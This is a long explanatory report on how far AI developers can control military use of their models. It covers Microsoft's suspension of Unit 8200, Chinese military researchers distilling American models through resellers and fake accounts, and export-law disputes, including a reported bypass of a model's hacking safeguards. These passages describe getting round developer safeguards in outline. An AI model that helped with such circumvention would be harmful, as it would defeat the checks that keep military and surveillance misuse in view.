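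Smith did not name the unit. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries the Guardian's account, identified it as Unit 8200. The article reported that the unit appears to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation, before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army responded to the Guardian's questions. Microsoft's announcement came about seven weeks after the first article.

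In *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, an Israeli security official said that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. The official spoke anonymously and had an obvious motive to play down the loss, but the early removal of the data makes the claim plausible. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the army from moving the work to any of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the army controls. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee campaign against the contracts, called the decision an unprecedented win but pointed out that most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military was intact.

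Lawfare, a website on national security law, presents the case as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. The company could cut off its service, but it had less power to limit the surveillance, because the unit owned its recordings and could rent storage elsewhere. A fine-tuned model on a host's computers would be harder to replace than storage. The ministry could take its training examples to another company, but it would have to tune and test a different model. If the host's model was much better than the alternatives, suspension could do real damage.

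In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary* described five changes. The most important is a stricter human rights review before the company signs national security contracts. Microsoft is also reconsidering how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. It will review its policies periodically as projects and political circumstances change, with closer attention to conflict zones. Employees will get more guidance on the rules and can now report concerns about the company's technology anonymously.

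These measures suit the problem fairly well. Microsoft won't read its customers' files, so it needs to ask more before signing and hear more from the people who work on the contract. Microsoft does not explain its interest in clearances, but an employee with a clearance might know about a customer's secret project and be forbidden to report it. The company also gives no criteria for rejecting a contract, so it is hard to judge whether the new review would have stopped the Unit 8200 project.

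### Google's Nimbus contract

Microsoft was free to suspend services to Unit 8200 because the ministry had accepted its standard terms. Israel's government appears to have denied Google and Amazon that freedom in Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that it signed with them in 2021. The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported in October 2025 that neither company may suspend or withdraw Israel's access, even if Israel breaks the company's terms of service. They cited leaked finance ministry documents, including a version of the contract. The Guardian's sources said that Microsoft's bid had suffered because the company refused some of Israel's demands.

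Google has said that ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. This is consistent with the leak, because a ministry can agree to rules in a contract that also takes away the supplier's usual means of enforcing them. Google could still object or sue, but it would have to keep providing the service in the meantime. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check what exceptions it contains.

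Israeli officials had reason to want such a clause. +972 Magazine describes a 2022 legal opinion in which Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Since September 2025, other defence ministries that depend on a foreign AI company have also known that the company might cut them off, and a large customer can ask for a promise that it won't. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon under Nimbus, Amazon reportedly lacked the previous host's power to suspend the unit's service.

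### Chinese military researchers and distillation

A military that the developer would refuse as a customer can still obtain the model's answers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, covers more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases with military links.

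A Reuters article, republished in full by MyJoyOnline, describes how two of the projects used American models. Researchers in the PLA's Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely within military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a system that monitors and moderates social media.

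Neither request would necessarily have looked suspicious, because programmers often ask models to summarise code and companies routinely generate examples for text classifiers. A monitor that looks for dangerous content would have found little to flag. To detect the misuse, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to identify the people asking or notice that somebody was collecting answers in bulk.

The more alarming examples are weaker evidence against the American companies. A 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and support targeting decisions when communications are cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model during simulated operations at sea. The Reuters article doesn't identify an American model as the teacher in either case, and distillation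 is a standard way to fit any large model onto small hardware. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that the PLA was adapting language models from foreign developers, including Meta and OpenAI, for intelligence work.

Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It also repeated its warning about lost safeguards. Anthropic described its rules accurately, but the North University researchers evidently got their answers despite them. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters.

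A reseller mixes many customers' requests in one account, so even a host that catches the account may never learn that one of the customers was a military. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that services reselling access to American models operate openly in China. Anthropic has alleged that Chinese AI laboratories used 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from Claude, though it said it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the campaigns.

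Chinese military researchers also see distillation as a threat to their own models. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to mask the information that a model's public answers reveal.

### What a developer can enforce on each route

Hosted fine-tuning gives a developer the most control, provided that the developer keeps the right to use that control. The contract should name the units that will use the model and allow the host to run its own tests after each round of tuning. It should also permit suspension during an inquiry, because Unit 8200 moved its data within days, while Microsoft's investigation took weeks. None of these terms requires anyone to read classified prompts. If another company hosts the model, the developer needs that company to accept the same duties, since the host may be the only one with the records.

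**When the weights are on the customer's premises**, the developer has to rely on the customer's promises and their continuing business relationship. It can threaten to withhold updates, engineering support and the next model. That threat is serious for a ministry that wants the latest coding assistant, but a force that has tuned a model to find vehicles in drone pictures might use the same version for years. Supplying the model on a machine that prevents the customer from copying the weights would help, especially if the machine stopped working unless the developer renewed it periodically. But a military would have good reason to refuse a machine that a foreign company could switch off in wartime.

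A developer can make distillation slower and more expensive by limiting how many answers each account receives, checking who owns its customers, and closing accounts that collect answers in bulk. It may also be able to share what it learns with other developers, so that a blocked reseller can't simply switch to a competitor. It can't control how customers use the answers they have already collected.

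**Open weights** leave a developer with nothing to enforce except the licence.

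## What does export law require of the developer?

An American developer usually needs government approval before it helps a foreign military adapt a model for a weapon, even if the military belongs to an ally and anyone can download the model. It usually needs no approval just to publish general-purpose weights, whoever downloads them. The rules on remote access are the least settled. For years, US officials treated remote use of software as outside export law, but in June 2026 they ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models.

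The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and help with weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses) and most ordinary goods. Both apply to software and know-how as well as hardware. A company that breaks them can face heavy fines, and its staff can go to prison.

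### Helping with a weapon

ITAR controls the items on the US Munitions List, such as missiles and tanks, and the "technical data" needed to design, build or operate them. It also controls "defense services". A company provides a defense service when it helps a foreign person, including a government, design, develop, modify, maintain or use an item on the list, or when it gives military training to foreign forces.

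A general-purpose chatbot isn't on the Munitions List. But an American developer probably needs the State Department to approve a technical assistance agreement before its engineers help the German army fine-tune a model to pick out armoured vehicles for a guided missile. The missile is on the list, and the engineers would be helping to modify it. This applies even if the army could have downloaded the same model for free, because ITAR requires approval for defense services, including those that use only public information.

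Other jobs are harder to classify. The definition includes maintenance, so a model tuned to diagnose faults in tanks might qualify, while one tuned to answer soldiers' questions about pay would not. A company that offers every customer the same automated tuning service can argue that it isn't helping with any particular weapon, but that argument is weaker once its staff know what the customer is building and give advice.

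A model's answers can also be exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute and an expert who had analysed cases for the State Department's arms-export office. They asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Each model answered straightforward questions with information that ITAR would probably control in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

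According to Just Security's analysis, when a model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the exporter is probably the company that develops and runs the model. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering. A developer that hosts a fine-tuned model for a foreign ministry faces a real risk of this, because the tuning may have removed the refusals that kept controlled information from the customer.

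### Items, destinations and customers

Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. BIS's list of sensitive items no longer has an entry for model weights, so a developer can probably export an ordinary language model to most countries without a licence, unless the model has some other controlled function.

Whether a developer needs a licence can depend on the customer. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a rule on military end use restricts exports to the armed forces of a small group of countries, including China and Russia. For Russia it covers everything under the EAR, but for China it has long covered only certain listed items, so an unlisted model could fall outside it. A stricter rule on military intelligence covers any item under the EAR. Americans also need a licence to support military intelligence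 agencies in these countries, even if they use only items that the EAR does not control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes an Entity List of organisations that exporters generally can't supply without a licence.

A developer can't avoid these rules by failing to ask who its customer is. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software. One of its Chinese customers was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. BIS said that Cadence had "reason to know" this. The company admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and faced combined penalties of $140 million. An AI company that sold the university a closed model through a front company could face similar penalties.

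### The exemption for published material

The EAR do not apply to published software or technology, meaning anything its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The rules on military customers and the Entity List are part of the EAR, so they don't apply to published weights. When researchers at China's Academy of Military Science downloaded a Llama model, Meta did not need a licence for their copy. Llama's terms restrict what people may do with the model but let them share it, so it probably counts as published, though the wording could be read differently.

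Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exemption for published weights to free access to information, which the US First Amendment protects. The exemption also has a practical reason, since a licence can't keep a foreign army from something anyone can download. Weights are not exempt until they are published, so BIS might still order a developer not to release them. It is an open question whether BIS could lawfully block publication that way, and the developer would have a serious free-speech argument against it.

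ITAR's exemption for information in the "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's exemption for published information. According to Just Security, it depends on specific channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that would ordinarily be published. Information can count as published under the EAR and still not qualify under ITAR. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down design files for a 3D-printed pistol, although people had already downloaded about 100,000 copies. A developer that posted a model specially tuned to guide missiles could expect similar treatment. General-purpose weights are different because they were never arms data.

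### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to its control list for the first time. The change was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips. The new control applied to what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, more than almost any model had needed at the time.

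*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in the online AI policy archive AGORA, reproduces most of the rule's text. A company needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere in the world. An exception allowed transfers to organisations based in 18 friendly places, including Germany, Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they stored the weights securely. For everyone else, BIS would presume that a licence should be denied. Singapore, Israel and Poland were not among the 18, so their defence ministries would probably have been unable to get the weights of the best closed American models.

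Under the rule, BIS also claimed jurisdiction over covered weights that foreign companies produced with American chips, and further training or compression did not release a model from control. Operators of approved data centres abroad could fine-tune a covered model if this took no more than 25% of the computing used in its original training, which would be ample for most military projects. But these operators could not have ties to military end users, including research agreements.

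Published weights were exempt, and they also limited which closed models were controlled. BIS would not control a closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the capabilities of the best published model. Each improvement in the best published model could therefore free some closed models from control. This was sensible, because denying a foreign army one model achieves little if it can download another that is just as good.

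The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation". Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the agency instead issued three guidance documents, including one on how to spot attempts to divert advanced chips. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, but no developer had to comply with it.

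### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a specific export now needs a licence and takes effect without public notice or comment. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This one was far broader. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, quotes it as requiring a licence before Anthropic could provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

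The order covered foreign users whether they were the British army or a Canadian shopkeeper. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

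Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats this factual dispute as unresolved.

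Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

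The second ground fits the order poorly. As Mayer Brown notes, the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the provision concerns particular countries, and a risk that China's army will obtain a model does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian to use it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented.

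### Is remote access an export?

A more basic objection is that Anthropic's customers never received the models. They sent prompts to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of software as an export when no software or technology was transferred. Mayer Brown says that companies relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter.

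Harvard Law Review finds further support for the objection in the EAR. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not reveal technology. The EAR also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The House of Representatives appeared to share the traditional view in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that authority. Even the AI Diffusion Rule let approved data centres offer remote access to covered models.

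The government had two plausible replies. The first is that access makes distillation possible. But distillation takes a great deal of work, much like reconstructing source code, and BIS doesn't treat that possibility as a release. The second is that the answers themselves are controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop an item on the control list. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some outputs. But Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole, even for uses such as planning a holiday, and he did not identify any controlled item that they helped to develop.

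Anthropic could also have argued that the models were published, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. Harvard Law Review considers this plausible. The argument works best as a fallback, because without it there was an export only if using a model counts as receiving it. In that case, offering the model to the whole public looks like publication.

Under the older opinions, a developer has not exported its model if a foreign ministry fine-tunes it on the developer's computers, because the ministry changes the weights but never receives them. ITAR might still apply if the developer's staff help the ministry adapt the model for a weapon. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, which suggests that a developer takes a greater legal risk by sending closed weights to a ministry's own servers than by hosting the fine-tuning.

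### How the dispute ended

The government eased its restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick's letter didn't mention Fable 5, the weaker model the public had been using.

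The US lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A foreign ministry considering tuning a model on Anthropic's computers might want to know whether its own work could count as malicious activity.

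Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court therefore ruled on whether using a model can be an export. Members of Congress had also questioned the order, and a June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called it a "significant new application" of export powers.

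BIS has not given up the claim. In July its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before a release. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would publish a temporary classification for all models above certain technical thresholds. A developer could then at least find out whether it needed a licence before signing a contract with a foreign ministry.

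In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the control-list entry for model weights. The rule's new restrictions, in force since November 19, apply to chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

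Chip exports to Singapore now also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. Singapore's defence laboratory can download any open-weight model without American permission, but its suppliers may need a licence to sell it the hardware for fine-tuning a large model.

### Rules outside the United States

Most other exporters of advanced technology base their controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states agree on common control lists. China is not a member. Each state applies the lists through its own law. The munitions list has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22), and SIPRI explains the two tests for whether a model falls under them.

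Software is controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. A general model from Mistral would not normally meet this test, but a version fine-tuned to recognise targets for a particular missile probably would. Fine-tuning can therefore turn an uncontrolled model into a controlled one. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach its specified performance. A model's basic algorithms have too many other uses to qualify. Training data might qualify, because people often select and label it for one purpose. SIPRI points out that many arms makers build their own datasets, which makes the purpose easier to prove.

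Many cases are unclear. A model tuned to summarise intelligence reports is plainly for military use, but it may not be "specially designed" for any item on the munitions list. States interpret "specially designed" differently, so the same model could need a licence in one country and not in another.

Catch-all controls cover some unlisted items because of how the customer will use them. They typically apply to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has such a clause, and it treats sending software electronically as an export. A European developer needs authorisation if the authorities tell it that an unlisted item is or may be for military use in an embargoed country. If the developer already knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation.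 The regulation defines military use mainly as building an item into weapons or using it to produce them, so a model for army paperwork might not be covered. Another clause covers surveillance tools that a customer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of war.

EU member states license their own arms exports, using shared criteria. If Mistral tunes models to steer Singapore's drones, for example, whether the result is military software and needs a licence depends mainly on French law.

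The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 adds standards for governments to apply to exports of conventional arms, such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, and their ammunition and parts. It does not list AI models. Its parties must refuse an export if they know the buyer would use it for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. They must also assess whether other exports could contribute to serious violations of the law of war. These duties fall on states, so they affect a developer only when its government considers a licence application. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

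A deeper problem, according to SIPRI, is that states have never agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to deserve special restrictions. It suggests that they could start with specific cases, such as building a model into a fully autonomous weapon, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk customers. Enforcement would still be hard, because customs officers can't see model weights being sent across a border electronically, and investigators may need a forensic audit of the sender's computers to prove the transfer happened.

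### The same job for an ally, for an embargoed state and by download

Suppose an American company has published the weights of a vision model. An army wants to fine-tune it on 20,000 labelled pictures taken by drones so that it can find armoured vehicles and pass their positions to an attack drone. The table covers the case where the published model has no features specific to weapons.

| | Germany, with the company's help | China, with the company's help | Either country, by download alone |
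|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Published, so no licence | Published, so no licence | Published, so no licence |
| Engineers' help | Needs State Department approval | Needs approval, which US policy is to refuse | The company gives none |
| Tuned weights | Probably arms-related software, which the approval would have to cover | The company cannot lawfully supply them | The army makes them itself, so the company exports nothing |

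For work with Germany, the company would tell the State Department what it planned to do, who would be involved and what data they would share, and the department would probably approve. The department could attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the tuned model to another country and, for some sales, later checks by American officials. Since 2024, approved organisations in Britain and Australia have been able to receive many defense services without a separate licence.

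The company should not start work for China's military. A single video call in which an engineer explained how to label the pictures could break the law, even if no one sent a file. If the company had kept its weights closed, sending them could be a separate violation under the EAR, depending on which part of the military made the request and whether BIS had given notice.

If the company hosted the tuned model itself, it would not send any weights. It would still need to consider whether its assistance was a defense service and whether the model's answers contained controlled data. BIS could also send the company a letter like the one Anthropic received, although a court might not uphold that letter.

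If the developer only offers its model for download, foreign armies can fine-tune it without the developer breaking American export law. The developer can also publish a general guide to fine-tuning. But if an army's engineer writes to ask why the model keeps mistaking tractors for tanks, a helpful reply could count as a defense service. The developer's safest course is not to answer, but then it won't learn whether the army has fixed the problem.

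## When is a developer answerable for what the military does?

A developer is rarely answerable in law just because an army committed a crime with its model. The legal risk becomes serious when the developer knows about such crimes and keeps giving help that makes them easier. An export licence permits the sale but doesn't remove that risk, because lawyers still dispute whether it would protect an executive on trial for complicity. A developer has wider responsibilities under the United Nations' standards for business than under criminal law, but no court enforces those standards directly.

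### The armed force must review its weapons

The armed force has the main duty. It must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever software it uses. Its state is responsible for any violations. Commanders can also be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they should have known of them and did nothing. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues for applying this doctrine of command responsibility when armed forces use AI to select targets.

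Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine in advance whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China, France and Germany are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Singapore are not, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. The duty falls on the state, so the developer doesn't have to carry out a review and has no right to see one.

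A model that guides a missile needs review because it is part of a weapon, unlike one that calculates soldiers' pay. A model that recommends targets to an officer is harder to classify. The ministry could call it an office tool, because the officer makes the decision. But if officers approve nearly everything it suggests, the model largely determines whom they attack. Many lawyers would review it, but states haven't agreed that review is required.

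Article 36 doesn't mention modifications, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it. Lawyers can apply this advice to fine-tuning by analogy. An army that tunes a drone's vision model to find boats as well as trucks has given the drone a new function, so it should review the drone again. Tuning on more pictures of the same trucks doesn't change the drone's function but may still change its behaviour, since even small, harmless datasets can undo safety training. The amount of new data is therefore a poor guide to whether a new review is needed. It would be better to run the same tests after every round of tuning and have lawyers review the system again if the results change.

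Those tests have to be large. If a model wrongly marks ambulances as targets at a rate p, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent test pictures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model wrongly marks a fraction p of ambulances as targets, the chance that it makes no errors on n pictures of ambulances falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To be 95% confident that the model marks fewer than one ambulance in 1,000, the army would need to test it on about 3,000 pictures of ambulances, taken in the conditions where it will use the drone, without a single error. It would need another 3,000 pictures for field hospitals.

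The army can test the tuned model itself, but only the developer can say what data the original was trained on, which failures the developer's tests found, and which cautious behaviours came from filters outside the weights. On a hosted service, the developer also has to warn the army before changing the underlying model, or the army may use a system its lawyers never reviewed. A developer can promise all this in a tuning contract, but an army that downloads open weights gets only what the developer has published.

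### When the exporting state shares responsibility

A state can also be responsible for helping another state break international law. Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, applies only if the helping state knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state did it. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2007 that this rule is part of customary law, which binds all states.

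Lawyers disagree about what the rule requires beyond knowledge. Under the Commission's commentary, the state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act, which governments rarely do when they approve an export. Many scholars think near-certain knowledge should be enough. Jørgensen (2017) observes in *State Responsibility for Aiding or Assisting International Crimes* that legal regulation of the arms trade has evolved slowly, which is one reason lawyers turn to general rules like this one.

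Suppose the US government approves a company's work on a model for an ally's missiles, and UN investigators later find that the ally is using those missiles against hospitals. The first approval probably doesn't make the United States responsible, because it did not know the missiles would be used that way. Renewing the approval after the findings might. If the ally had instead fine-tuned a model whose weights were published, the government would have approved nothing, so it would be hard to identify any help it gave.

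The ICRC reads the Geneva Conventions' duty to "ensure respect" for the law of war as requiring states to influence other states' behaviour as well as their own, a reading the United States disputes. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice refused Nicaragua's request for emergency orders against Germany over its support for Israel, but reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to a party to a conflict. Whether a general-purpose model counts as arms under those obligations is an open question.

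### Knowledge and purpose in complicity

The rules on assistance between states don't bind companies. But under the criminal law of complicity, a company or its executives can be held responsible for a crime that someone else carried out. A prosecutor generally has to prove that the crime happened, that the defendant's help made it easier, and that the defendant had the required state of mind.

Legal systems differ most over the state of mind a supplier must have to be liable for aiding a crime. A knowledge standard requires only that the supplier knew its help would contribute to the crime, while a purpose standard requires that it helped in order to make the crime easier. The difference matters a great deal for companies, whose motive is usually money. If an AI company knew that an army was using its model to pick out hospitals for attack, and kept tuning it because the contract paid well,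 it would meet the knowledge standard but could dispute that it met the purpose standard.

The clearest example of a convicted supplier is Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard gas. After 1984 he was Iraq's only supplier. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian forces and civilians and against its own Kurdish population.

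Dutch courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because they could not prove the necessary intent, but convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The appeal court convicted him even though it found that he had acted purely for profit. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, Dutch law requires only that an accomplice knowingly accept a reasonable chance of the result. The evidence against van Anraat went further, showing he knew that his chemical became mustard gas, that Iraq was at war and that it had already used the gas. His help had to make the attacks easier, but it did not have to be indispensable. The appeal court sentenced him to 17 years, which the Dutch Supreme Court cut by six months because the case had taken so long. In 2010 the European Court rejected his complaint.

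Thiodiglycol also has civilian uses, such as in inks and dyes, so a developer can't assume it is exempt from this law because its product has innocent uses. But the comparison with a language model has limits. International law had banned poison gas since 1925, and there is little doubt why a country that has already gassed people wants the chemical. Most of what an army does with a language model is lawful, and investigators may struggle to show that the model contributed to a particular attack. The Dutch appeal court also warned traders in general that they could become involved in very serious crimes if they did not "exercise increased vigilance".

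A second Dutch case concerned Guus Kouwenhoven, a timber trader who helped supply weapons to Charles Taylor's government in Liberia. *The “Kouwenhoven” Case* (2021) describes the test as whether he consciously accepted the probability that war crimes would follow from his material support. An appeal court convicted him in 2017.

A trial in Sweden may show how far this reasoning extends to a company that supplied no weapons. Prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, two former leaders of the oil company Lundin, of complicity in war crimes in what is now South Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They allege that the company asked Sudan's government to have its forces secure an area for oil exploration, and that the two men understood, or were indifferent to, the unlawful attacks this would involve. Both deny it. *Lundin Oil Case* (Chang, 2026) reports a lawyer's view that Swedish courts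 can hear the case because the alleged crimes are so serious and are sufficiently connected to Sweden.

The trial ended on May 28, 2026, but the Stockholm district court has postponed its judgment from December 3, 2026 to February 17, 2027 because the judges need more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). A defence lawyer told Johansson (*Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026) that anything but a full acquittal was unthinkable. If the court convicts, a developer could have more reason to worry about what it asks or encourages a military to do, as well as what it supplies.

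American courts have moved the other way. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, sued Cisco for building surveillance technology that they said helped the Chinese government find and torture them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law.

The work that the plaintiffs alleged resembles a tuning contract in several ways. They said that Cisco designed the system to identify Falun Gong believers from their internet activity, promised in its marketing to serve the campaign against them, and kept upgrading the system from California. Cisco denies the allegations, but the courts had to assume at this stage that they were true.

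On June 23, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three. The majority held that courts may not create new kinds of claim under the statute, so nobody can use it to sue a company for aiding such abuses. Justice Barrett's opinion allowed claims only for three historic offences, including piracy. By eight votes to one, the justices also held that a separate law on torture does not cover those who only help. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the majority had closed the courts to almost every future victim.

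The ruling left open whether knowledge is enough or purpose is required. The appeals court in New York required purpose in 2009, when it rejected a claim against Talisman, a Canadian company that had also drilled for oil in Sudan. The appeals court in California held in 2023 that knowledge was enough. The Supreme Court also did not declare such help lawful. American prosecutors can still charge a person who aids a war crime, and other countries' courts don't have to follow the ruling.

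| Legal system | State of mind required of a helper |
|---|---|
| International Criminal Court, aiding a crime | Purpose of facilitating the crime, though one trial chamber read this more loosely |
| International Criminal Court, contributing to a group's crime | Intentional contribution, knowing that the group intends the crime |
| Netherlands | Knowingly accepting a reasonable chance of the crime |
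| Sweden | Intent, which includes indifference to a risk the person has recognised |
| France, for crimes against humanity | Knowledge that others are committing or will commit them |
| United States, federal criminal law | Intent to help the crime succeed, which prosecutors may prove from active help with full knowledge |

The first two rows show why it is misleading to say that the International Criminal Court (ICC) simply requires purpose. In *Bemba and others*, a trial chamber held that the purpose requirement applies to the act of helping, not to the crime. On that reading, nearly every arms seller would meet the requirement, since sellers mean to supply something useful. The Rethinking SLIC blog post *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* argues that this stretches the text too far, and that prosecutors don't need it because they can use the rule on groups instead.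 The court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, under that rule in 2014 for helping to supply the weapons that fighters used to attack a village.

The International Criminal Court's rule on contributing to a group's crimes applies only if the group has a common purpose that includes crime. A whole defence ministry rarely fits that description, though a unit running a campaign of torture might. The court can try a company's executives but not the company itself. It can usually try only crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's citizens, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

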